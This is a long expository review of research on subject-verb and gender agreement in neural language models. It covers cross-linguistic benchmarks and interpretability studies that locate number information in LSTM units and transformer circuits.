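- **Agreement with objects.** A Basque verb agrees with its objects as well as its subject.

Táboas García and Wanner (2025), in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, give a Spanish sentence with a gender attractor:

| Las | voluntarias | que | ayudaron | a | los | refugiados | cayeron | enfermas |
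|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (feminine plural) | volunteers (feminine plural) | who | helped | to | the (masculine plural) | refugees (masculine plural) | fell | ill (feminine plural) |

It means "the volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill". The incorrect form is the masculine "enfermos", which matches "refugiados". Both nouns are plural and either group could fall ill, so neither number nor meaning indicates the correct form.

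A gender error is harder to interpret than a number error. Most English plurals end in "-s", but nothing in the French word "maison" (house) shows that it is feminine. A model that gives an adjective the wrong gender may have made it agree with the wrong noun, or may have used the right noun but assigned it the wrong gender. Researchers therefore also need to test the sentence without an attractor ("las voluntarias cayeron enfermas", the female volunteers fell ill), which shows only whether the model assigns the noun the right gender.

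### A verb that agrees with three nouns

In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues tested number agreement in four languages, but always between two words. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, chose Basque, where one verb can agree in number with three nouns:

| Kutxazain-ek | bezeroa-ri | liburu-ak | eman | dizkiote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cashiers (plural, ergative) | customer (singular, dative) | books (plural, absolutive) | gave | they-them-to-her/him |

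This means "the cashiers gave the books to the customer". The ergative case marks the subject of a verb that has an object, the absolutive marks the object, and the dative marks the recipient. If the verb has no object, its subject takes the absolutive. The ending "-ak" can mark either a plural absolutive or a singular ergative. Word order is also fairly free, so "pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu" can mean that the person sees the trees or that the tree sees the people.

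Ravfogel and colleagues hid one verb in each sentence and trained an LSTM to say whether each of the three phrases the verb can agree with was singular, plural or absent. The network read the words on both sides of the hidden verb because these phrases can come after it. It was trained only on this task, using 935,730 Wikipedia sentences, so it was not a language model. The table gives its accuracy in percent. For the last two rows, the researchers restricted both the training and test sentences.

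| Sentences | Ergative | Absolutive | Dative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.1 | 93.8 | 98.0 |
| All, with endings showing number but not case | 86.0 | 93.3 | 97.3 |
| Only one verb | 90.6 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| Only one verb, and no "-ak" | 92.6 | 97.2 | 99.1 |

The dative score is the highest but the least informative. Only about 3.5% of the sentences contain a dative, so always answering "absent" would score about 96.5%. The network found only 55% of the datives.

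A similar network trained on English had exceeded 99% accuracy, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that Basque agreement is harder to learn. But part of the gap arises because Basque speakers often leave out the subject, and the network can't determine a missing noun's number from grammar alone. In 55% of the sentences whose verb shows a plural ergative, no word has the plural ergative ending.

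To avoid this problem, the researchers used a second task in which they removed the case endings from the nouns, left the verbs intact, and trained the network to restore the endings. Its F1 score, which combines the share of endings it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 83.2 for "-ak" and 78.2 for the plural ergative "-ek". In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), its score for "-ak" was 84.1 when the nearest verb was the noun's own verb and 76.9 when it was not. This suggests that the network partly relied on the nearest verb, although the two groups of sentences also differed in the distance between noun and verb.

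### The same templates in five languages

To compare languages directly, Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) created the test set CLAMS by translating Marvin and Linzen's templates into French, German, Hebrew and Russian, as described in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*. For each language, they trained LSTM language models five times from different starting values on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with chance at 50%.

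| Construction | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 91 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63 | 74 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 60 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | 55 | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 89 | 99 | 74 | 100 | 95 |

English has the lowest or nearly the lowest accuracy in every row where a phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb, so an LSTM's failure on these sentences in English is partly due to the language. Mueller and colleagues had expected languages with more word endings to do better, because endings give frequent clues to sentence structure. Without German, the languages rank in the same order by average accuracy as by complexity of word forms. But four languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one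 time in 24, and with German included the correlation drops to 0.4.

An experiment that changes only the word endings is better evidence. Mueller and colleagues report that Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen added case markers to English text in 2019 and found that an LSTM's agreement accuracy rose.

Training one LSTM on all five languages gave it five times as much text but lowered its average accuracy by at least three points in every language. The multilingual version of BERT scored 92% across a prepositional phrase in English but 62% in Hebrew and 56% in Russian. Attractors can't be the main reason for the low Hebrew and Russian scores, since it also scored only 70% and 65% on simple sentences in those languages. Mueller and colleagues suspect the cause is its vocabulary of more than 100,000 word pieces, which is shared across many languages and probably favours the Latin alphabet.

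CLAMS tests only singular against plural in the third person. It translates English templates, which makes the languages comparable but leaves out features that English lacks, including gender agreement.

### Gender in French

An, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, tested gender with two nouns joined by "et" (and). Such a subject has no single head. In French, the adjective is masculine if either noun is masculine, and feminine only if both are feminine:

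| Les | prix | et | les | dépenses | sont | importants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | prices (masculine) | and | the | expenses (feminine) | are | large (masculine) |

An and colleagues compared the surprisal of "importants" and "importantes" in four models. Three were trained on about half a million words, and the fourth, an LSTM, on 138 million. With a single noun as subject ("les dépenses sont importantes"), all four got number right, but only the fourth model's choice of gender depended on the noun. The researchers suggest this is because adjectives after "to be" are rarer in text than verbs. The test sentences may also be hard because "les" is the same for both genders, so the model can get the gender only from the noun itself.

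With two nouns, the large LSTM preferred the masculine whenever the second noun was masculine, and the feminine when both were feminine. When the first was masculine and the second feminine, as in the example, it had no clear preference. It seemed to add up the two genders, with more weight on the nearer noun, instead of applying the French rule.

The LSTM's predictions did depend on the structure around the nouns. In "nous avons accepté les prix et les dépenses étaient importantes" ("we accepted the prices and the expenses were large"), only "dépenses" is the subject of "étaient", and the LSTM followed the gender of the second noun alone. After "je croyais que" ("I thought that"), both nouns belong to the subject, and the same mixed-gender pairs again produced no clear preference. A nearest-noun rule would have given the same answer in both contexts.

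Models can also favour one gender whatever the noun. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, looked for such defaults in the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. Their method follows a chosen word through the network and splits the final score z of each possible next word into three parts:

z = β + γ + b,

where β comes from the chosen word, γ from everything else, and b is a constant. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet", the score of a plural verb depended strongly on the subject, but the score of a singular verb did not. The network's fixed weights already favoured the singular, so mainly plural subjects had to change the outcome.

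They found the same asymmetry for "he" and "she" in sentences such as "the father likes the woman, because he/she", with the masculine as the default. Both pronouns are grammatical, so the method shows which noun the pronoun's score came from, not whether the model was right. The result is evidence about English pronouns for people, and only indirectly about grammatical gender in French. But a masculine default would distort an average just as a singular default does, so scores should be reported separately for each gender.

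In French, a participle after the auxiliary "avoir" agrees with its object rather than the subject if the object comes first, and otherwise stays masculine singular. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) uses the pair below to test translation systems.

| French | English | Participle |
|---|---|---|
| la femme qui a **vu** une souris | the woman who saw a mouse | The object comes later, so the default form |
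| la femme que votre frère a **vue** | the woman that your brother saw | Feminine, to match "femme" |

In the second phrase, the subject "frère" (brother) is the attractor, so a model that always made the participle agree with the subject would be wrong. Of the three systems tested in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Google's produced the correct "vue" and the other two produced "vu". The error could come from attraction to "frère" or from using "vu" as the default form. Reversing the genders distinguishes these causes, because only attraction would produce "vue" in "l'homme que votre sœur a vu" ("the man that your sister saw").

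Ordinary text contains few hard cases of this rule, as *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* showed with a French corpus. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of minimal pairs in Quebec French, also includes the rule.

### Results across 101 languages

MultiBLiMP covers verbs and participles that agree with their subjects in number, person or gender. It includes 101 languages, which makes it difficult to decide what counts as an error. In Turkish treebanks, 84% of plural subjects that come before the verb take a singular verb, compared with 1% in Dutch, so a test that marked the Turkish singular as wrong would penalise correct Turkish. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured how often subjects match their verbs or participles in each language, and dropped a type of agreement from a language if the match rate was reliably below 90%. They kept uncertain cases, so some sentence pairs in less documented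 languages may not contain a real error.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for four models without chat training.

| Model | Verb, number | Verb, person | Verb, gender | Participle, number | Participle, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 84.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 87.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 87.2 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
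| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 79.8 | 85.0 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 80.9 |
| Languages tested | 90 | 87 | 34 | 35 | 26 |

The columns cover different languages, so they can't show which feature is harder, though gender looks no harder than number here. When the researchers adjusted for factors such as how common a language is online, person agreement gave the widest margins between correct and incorrect sentences. They point out that first- and second-person subjects are mostly a handful of pronouns, whereas a model has to learn number and gender for thousands of nouns.

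Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of text in a language. The largest Llama model averaged 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%. Goldfish models have only 125 million parameters, and each learns a single language from at most a gigabyte of text. They did significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 39 of 70 languages and worse in seven. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports that on Icelandic, Goldfish scored 98.4%, the largest Llama 91.0%, and EuroLLM, a model for European languages, 67.8%. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" because the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages.

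Larger models also do better within the same model family. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's average accuracy from 86.9% to 90.2%, with significant gains in 48 languages and no significant losses. Chat training lowered accuracy by about three points across the 42 models.

Táboas García and Wanner reached a different conclusion about size. They tested 25 models on more than 5,000 hand-written examples in Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. For each item they calculated

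score = average of P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(incorrect)]

over the incorrect forms. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The score is not a percentage of right answers, since a model that favoured the correct form by three to two every time would be right on every item but score only 0.6.

| Model | Language | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| alBETO | Spanish | 12 million | 0.79 |
| GPT2-Spanish | Spanish | 125 million | 0.92 |
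| BERTino | Italian | 68 million | 0.91 |
| ItalianBERT | Italian | 110 million | 0.90 |
| RuGPT3 | Russian | 125 million | 0.92 |
| RuRoBERTa | Russian | 355 million | 0.91 |
| XGLM | Several | 564 million | 0.87 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Several | 1.2 billion | 0.86 |
| Salamandra | Several | 7.8 billion | 0.93 |

Size made little difference among the monolingual models and more among the multilingual ones. But these models also differ in design and training text, and the monolingual ones all have fewer than 400 million parameters. The Llama comparison is better evidence about size because it covers a wider range of sizes within one model family.

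The hardest construction was the one in "the volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill". Even Salamandra did poorly on it in all four languages when there was an attractor, especially in Russian, where it scored 0.52, barely better than no preference. Outside this construction, Salamandra scored below 0.8 only on Italian verbs after an object relative clause. In most other constructions, adding an attractor lowered scores surprisingly little. Multilingual models also had trouble with Italian and Portuguese articles, possibly because a one-letter article such as "o" can look like the start of another word.

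Táboas García and Wanner also tested the effect of word order in Spanish. In "los albañiles a los que ayudó el fontanero trabajan" ("the bricklayers whom the plumber helped work"), the attractor "fontanero" comes right before the main verb. They moved it in front of "ayudó" (helped), expecting the sentence to become easier, but most models did worse. The change puts two verbs side by side, which is unusual in Spanish, so the unfamiliar word order may have hurt the models more than having the attractor next to the main verb.

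### When one form serves two cases

Case endings can rule out an attractor as the subject only if they are unambiguous. They are often ambiguous because one form serves two cases, which linguists call syncretism. In German, "die Demonstrationen" (the demonstrations) can be a subject or an object, but the dative "den Demonstrationen" can't be a subject. Hartsuiker and colleagues found in 2003 that German speakers make more attraction errors after "die" than after "den". Cue-based retrieval, a theory of how people find the subject in memory, predicts this difference.

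In *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, Turk and Neu (2026) looked for the same effect in small GPT-2-style models, one per language. They measured how far the surprisal of an incorrect plural verb fell when the attractor changed from singular to plural. A larger fall means stronger attraction. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Language | Change with a syncretic form | Change with a distinct form |
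|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 (0.29) | −0.54 (0.24) |
| German | −0.60 (0.32) | −0.66 (0.35) |
| Russian | −0.54 (0.33) | −0.04 (0.28) |
| Turkish | −0.59 (1.23) | −0.69 (0.85) |

Turk and Neu don't state the unit. A fall of 2.0 makes the incorrect verb four times as probable if the unit is bits, or about seven times as probable if they used natural logarithms.

The English contrast is large, but syncretism may not be the cause. English nouns have a distinct form only in the possessive, so the researchers compared "the statue in the elves' garden**s**" with "the statue in the **elves'** gardens", making one noun plural at a time. Only "gardens" is next to the verb, and it was already plural when "elves'" became plural. A model that mostly followed the nearest noun would show the same pattern.

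German is a cleaner comparison because the attractor is in the same place in both versions, and the two falls were almost equal. Turk and Neu count German among the languages where the models match people, but their figures show attraction without a clear effect of syncretism. The Turkish result agrees with experiments in which syncretism made no difference to people. However, the Turkish standard errors are larger than the effects, so the result is also compatible with a sizeable difference. The ambiguous ending in Turkish is also on the subject head, not on the attractor.

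In Russian, a singular noun can look like a plural subject. The genitive singular "kraski" (of paint) has the same form as the plural subject "kraski" (paints), while the genitive plural "krasok" doesn't. In Natalia Slioussar's 2018 experiments, people made more errors after the singular "kraski" than after the plural "krasok" because they were responding to the plural-looking form.

Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues (2024), in *Of Models and Men*, tested two Russian models on 64 of Slioussar's sentences, each in eight versions. Overall accuracy was high. The 13-billion-parameter ruGPT-3.5 made errors only when the subject was plural and the attractor was singular. It scored 95% on those sentences, and ruBERT scored 86%.

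For the genitive sentences, Bazhukov and colleagues report a preliminary sign that ruGPT-3.5 behaves as people do. They estimate the log-probability score of an incorrect plural verb at −2.52 after a singular like "kraski" and −2.77 after a plural like "krasok". They left a term of −0.26 out of the first figure because it was not statistically significant. Including it lowers that figure to −2.78, and the difference disappears. Turk and Neu's smaller Russian model likewise showed almost no difference between the two forms.

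Equal scores could mean that both forms attract the verb or that neither does. A masculine noun such as "kontsert" (concert) would provide the missing comparison, because its genitive singular, "kontserta", is neither plural nor identical to the plural subject form "kontserty".

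## Locating the agreement signal inside a model

Two models can get the same score on "the keys to the cabinet are" by different computations. One might find the subject head, while the other stores the number of the first noun until a verb is due. Better test sentences can distinguish these two, but a third rule may also fit the new sentences. So some researchers look inside the model for the place where it stores the subject's number, and change the number there to see whether the verb changes with it.

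### What probes and interventions can prove

While a network processes a sentence, each of its units takes on a value, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations, for instance to tell singular subjects from plural ones. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results, and answers "plural" if the total is above a threshold t:

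w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t.

If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the subject's number in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* also warns that the probe may have learned to solve the task itself. Keeping the probe simple reduces this risk.

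A causal intervention changes an activation and measures how the model's output changes. The researcher can remove a component's contribution or replace its activation with the one from another sentence. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this replacement "activation patching" and describes it as a standard way to locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a clear result proves | What it leaves open |
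|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a classifier to predict number from activations | The activations contain the number | Whether the model uses it |
| Removal | Sets an activation to zero or to its average | The model needs the component for these sentences | Whether the component carries number or does some other necessary job |
| Swapping | Copies in the activation from a sentence with the other number | The component carries number information that affects the verb | How the model chose that noun |

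A missing effect proves much less. If a model does equally well without a unit, another unit may carry the same information.

### Reading number from an LSTM word by word

Giulianelli and colleagues probed the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word, they recorded the memory, the output and the three gates of each layer, and they trained a probe on each of these to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. Across the words of a sentence, the probe on the second layer's memory averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the LSTM chose the correct verb form and 65% on those where it didn't.

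Next they trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it on activations from all the other positions. Probes trained on positions between the subject and verb worked well across that span, but probes trained on the subject or the verb did not transfer. The LSTM therefore seems to store number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form over the words that follow.

In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes did worse at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor they scored below chance, which suggests that the memory now held the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the memory no longer contained the number by then, but a probe with no information would score about 50%.

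To test whether the LSTM uses the information the probes detect, the researchers paused it just after the subject and adjusted its activations slightly to move the probe's answer towards the correct one. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In "an official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", this lowered the log-probability of the wrong form, "suggest", from −5.70 to −6.44. The log-probability of the correct form stayed almost the same (−5.75 before and −5.69 after), so the LSTM now gave the correct form the higher probability.

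Accuracy on the sentences from Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on the nonce versions from 70.7% to 75.6%. The test has only 41 original sentences and 369 nonce ones, so the LSTM got only three more originals and 18 more nonce sentences right. The correction requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't improve a model in ordinary use, but it shows that the activations the probes rely on affect the choice of verb.

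### Two number units and a syntax unit

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested the model on template sentences, 600 for each combination of singular and plural. Removing either unit 776 or unit 988 brought accuracy close to chance on sentences with an attractor. No other unit had this effect consistently. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than ten points.

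| Sentences | Intact LSTM | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 study | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The Wikipedia sentences alone would not have revealed unit 988, because they mix easy and hard cases.

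In both number units, the forget gate, which retains old memory, stays close to 1 between the subject and the verb, while the input gate, which admits new information, stays close to 0. The memory therefore keeps the subject's number even when other nouns come between them. The input gate closes one word late, and the researchers speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", in which the second noun determines the number.

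Removing a single unit did no harm when the verb came soon after its subject, because other units also carry number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten that carry it over short distances and switch to the number of each new noun. When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always still carried the right number, and the researchers suspect that the short-range units interfered. This is compatible with the probes' failure after an attractor, because a probe trained on a whole layer combines the long-range units with many others that may have switched to the attractor's number.

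The number units also need a signal for when to hold their contents and when to update them. To look for one, the researchers trained a regression model to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count is six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". They chose the sentences so that a word's position did not predict the count. Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in this model. It stays active from the subject to the main verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then switches off.

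Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to both number units. While unit 1150 is active, these connections push the number units' forget gates open and their input gates shut. So the LSTM has a signal that follows the subject's whole phrase and controls how long the network stores number. It would not need this signal if it only matched the verb to the nearest noun.

The causal evidence is weaker for the syntax unit than for the number units. Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on most kinds of sentence with an attractor, but removing unit 1150 alone did not reduce it to chance. The syntax unit's control is also limited, since the LSTM failed on nested clauses, as Lakretz and colleagues later predicted from these units.

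### How transformers move and encode number

In a transformer, every layer updates a separate list of activations for each position in the text. Only the attention heads move information between positions, while the neurons that follow them in each layer work on one position at a time. A left-to-right model predicts the verb after "the keys to the cabinet" at the position of "cabinet", so the heads have to move the information that "keys" is plural to that position.

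*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms* measured the part that single neurons play in GPT-2 and two other transformers. The researchers took a beginning such as "the mother behind the cars" and computed the ratio

y = P(incorrect verb form) / P(correct verb form).

They then set one neuron to the value it would have if the subject were "mothers", left everything else unchanged, and recalculated y. The neuron's effect is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1. If y goes from 0.10 to 0.15, for example, the effect is 0.5.

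GPT-2's neurons showed two patterns of effects on agreement, depending on whether the verb came directly after its subject. When it did, the strongest effects grew from layer to layer up to the top. When anything stood in between, whether an attractor or just a single adverb, the strongest effects peaked in the bottom layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, showed the same two patterns, while XLNet, which learns from words in many different orders, showed only one.

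The researchers describe these patterns as two distinct mechanisms, but there may be a simpler explanation. In "the athlete confuses", GPT-2 predicts the verb at the subject's own position, so it doesn't have to move information about the subject's number. With an adverb in between, it must move that information to a later position before the top layer. The second pattern could reflect this extra step rather than a different way of finding the subject.

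Number can also have a recognisable form. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used probes to find it in BERT and then flipped it. They trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural subjects and treated its weights as a direction in the space of activations. After removing that direction, they trained another probe on what was left, and continued until they had eight directions. If b_j is one of these directions and λ_j is the activations' value along it, the altered activations are

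h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈).

With α = 1, a value of 3 becomes 0. This erases the grammatical number, so the model should guess and score about 50%. With α = 2, the same value becomes −3, which should encode the opposite number, so the model should choose the wrong verb nearly every time.

The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "the author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" blanked out. BERT got 91.7% of them right. When Hao and Linzen flipped the encoding of grammatical number at every position in layer 8 of 12, BERT got 84.6% wrong. They used α = 5, which turns a value of 3 into −12, so the altered activations may be more extreme than any that BERT normally produces. Smaller values of α gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

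The position that affected the model's agreement accuracy depended on the sentence. In "the author that the teachers admire", only "author" shows the subject's number, and flipping the number at that position alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "the author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" also shows the number, and flipping it at the subject's position alone had no effect. In the top layers, the number had moved to the position of the missing verb, and flipping it there, along directions the researchers had found at that position, brought accuracy down to 7.6%.

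Two checks make these results more convincing. Another 25 versions of BERT, trained from different starting values, behaved similarly. Flipping the eight number directions did not affect BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs, whereas changing eight random directions made perplexity about 53 times as high.

Left-to-right models seem to encode number in a similar way, and to share that encoding across languages. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced agreement in Google's Gemma 2B in English and Spanish. In both languages, the same attention head is mainly responsible for writing the subject's number at the position where the model predicts the verb. A small set of neurons in the last layers then converts this signal into a preference for one verb form. The number corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations.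 They found this direction using English sentences, and when they changed it in Spanish sentences, the model switched the number of the verb.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the attention heads used for present-tense agreement in 29 languages and five model families, and found that many languages share some of these heads but not all. English resembled languages with a full set of verb endings mainly in the third person singular, the only present-tense form in which its regular verbs take an ending. The models therefore seem to reuse heads where two languages require the same operation.

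### Three jobs and two measurements

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues found agreement circuits with fewer than 250 components in two models. These components were features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to extract from the activations, rather than single neurons. Yao and colleagues also cite later work that found circuits made of ordinary neurons can be just as small.

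Yao and colleagues also worked with ordinary neurons. They studied Pythia models, from the same family as those that Michaelov and Arnett had tracked through training. A minimal agreement circuit, they argue, has three jobs:

1. It recognises the subject's number and stores it.
2. It transports the number to the position where the model predicts the verb.
3. It raises the probability of the matching verb form there.

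Their sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". The basic measurement is the agreement gap, the average log-ratio between the two verb forms. For an original sentence b and its partner s, with correct verbs v_b and v_s, the gaps are

G_b = average of log [P(v_b | b) / P(v_s | b)]

G_s = average of log [P(v_b | s) / P(v_s | s)].

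If the model agrees correctly, G_b is positive and G_s is negative. The largest model studied, pythia-1b, has about a billion parameters. At the end of training, its G_b was +3.48 and its G_s was −3.48. These gaps are in natural logarithms, so the correct form was typically about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one.

To measure necessity, the researchers replaced the activations of a proposed circuit with their averages and calculated the gap again. To measure sufficiency, they replaced them with the activations from the partner sentence:

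necessity = (G_b − G_average) / G_b

sufficiency = (G_b − G_swapped) / (G_b − G_s).

For the final circuit in pythia-1b, averaging reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping changed the gap to −2.29, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. After the swap, the verb form that didn't match the subject was about ten times as probable as the one that did, although the sentence was the same.

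"Sufficient" here means only that changing the circuit's activations is nearly enough to change the verb, not that the circuit could produce agreement without the rest of the model.

Pythia-1b has 131,072 neurons at each position, so testing them one at a time would be slow. Yao and colleagues first ranked them with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method, which estimates each neuron's effect from its activation and how strongly the output depends on it. On a different task in GPT-2 Large, the method's estimates correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects of swapping, compared with 0.006 for an older method. Yao and colleagues used the ranking only to choose candidates, which they then checked with real interventions.

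### Stable behaviour, changing circuit

Yao and colleagues tracked pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m that differed in their random starting values. To get a pair of sentences right, a model had to choose the right verb in both. The models first went through a phase of preferring singular verbs, like the one Michaelov and Arnett describe. After that phase, at step 512 of 143,000, no model had reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and pythia-1b scored 99.0%.

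After that, the circuit changed even though accuracy changed little. For each point in training, the researchers counted how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject's position they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. The counts are estimates because they tested only certain set sizes and interpolated between them.

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
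|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In pythia-1b, the circuits did most of their shrinking between steps 2,000 and 18,000. After that, some kept shrinking and others grew a little, usually by adding neurons to the earlier set. The exception is seed 4, whose training went wrong at around step 123,000. It lost much of its ability to handle agreement then, and its final circuit shared almost no neurons with the earlier one.

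The route from subject to verb also changed. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 of pythia-1b carried nearly all of the agreement signal. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 was the most important. At the end of training, it scored 67% on the lower of the two measures, while the original leading head had fallen from 49% to 4%. The neurons before and after the heads shifted to the new route too. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models. So even a single model can produce nearly the same scores with different components at two points in its training.

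Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the average gap in pythia-1b grew from 3.21 to 3.48, but accuracy on the 192 pairs fell from 99.0% (two failures) to 94.8% (ten failures). All ten final errors were in sentences where the second noun had the opposite number to the subject. The researchers call it "somewhat mysterious" that the model became more confident on average but slightly more prone to attraction errors.

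### Eighteen neurons and one head

The final circuit in pythia-1b contains 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals at the subject's position. One of them has an average activation of 3.55 for plural nouns, −0.11 for singular nouns and −0.09 for words that are not nouns. The circuit has no matching set of singular detectors at the subject, so singular seems to be the model's default when these neurons are inactive.

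The head carries the signal to the last word before the verb. Changing a single direction within its output had about as much effect as changing all 256 dimensions. The other eight neurons are at that word, in layers 14 and 15. Three promote the correct verb form, and five work against it. Setting those five to their averages increased the agreement gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues do not explain why a model would learn neurons that oppose the right answer.

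The circuit accounts for most of the effect of the layers and positions that contain it. Averaging or swapping the head and all the neurons in those layers and positions gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%. The circuit alone gave 78% and 83%, with about one six-thousandth as many neurons.

The researchers found the circuit with prepositional phrases, and it mostly carried over to other sentences.

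| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| the guard near the doctors … | 78% | 83% |
| the guard that liked the doctor … | 86% | 89% |
| the guard that the doctor liked … | 76% | 80% |
| the guard … | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |

Activations from sentences with relative clauses also worked when the researchers put them into sentences with prepositional phrases. Activations from sentences where the subject, "the guard", comes right before the verb worked much less well (59%). This fits the difference that *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms* found between subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it.

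In the clearest failure, adding "often" after "the guard near the doctors" reduced sufficiency to 42%. The model still handled these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, so other components must account for much of its performance on them. The eight neurons before the verb may be specialised for positions at the end of a noun phrase.

The circuit also doesn't fully explain how the model gets from a noun to a verb. Yao and colleagues left out the neurons in the first layer because averaging them damaged the model's predictions in general. They suggest that number information may first arise in that layer. They chose some candidate neurons by hand and don't claim that their circuit is the smallest or best.

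Other samples of words might have given a different list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies and three random draws of words for each condition. On average, the circuits preserved about 90% to 94% of a model's accuracy. But the connections in circuits from two draws of equally frequent words differed about as much as those in circuits from common and rare words. The exact connections in a circuit therefore depend partly on the sample, so it is safer to draw conclusions about the general route from subject to verb.

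### When probe scores don't predict test scores

If a model's representation of sentence structure explains how well it handles agreement, then models whose activations show that structure more clearly should do better on agreement tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes recovered the grammatical links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject, rather than grammatical number. A probe's score was the share of links it got right.

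These scores did not predict accuracy on BLiMP. For subject-verb agreement, none of the three kinds of probe explained more than about 4% of the differences between models, and models with better probe scores did slightly worse, if anything. The only statistically reliable correlation was for pronouns like "himself". Agarwal and colleagues treat it with caution because a control probe, which they had trained on word meanings instead of syntax, also predicted scores on one of BLiMP's other tests.

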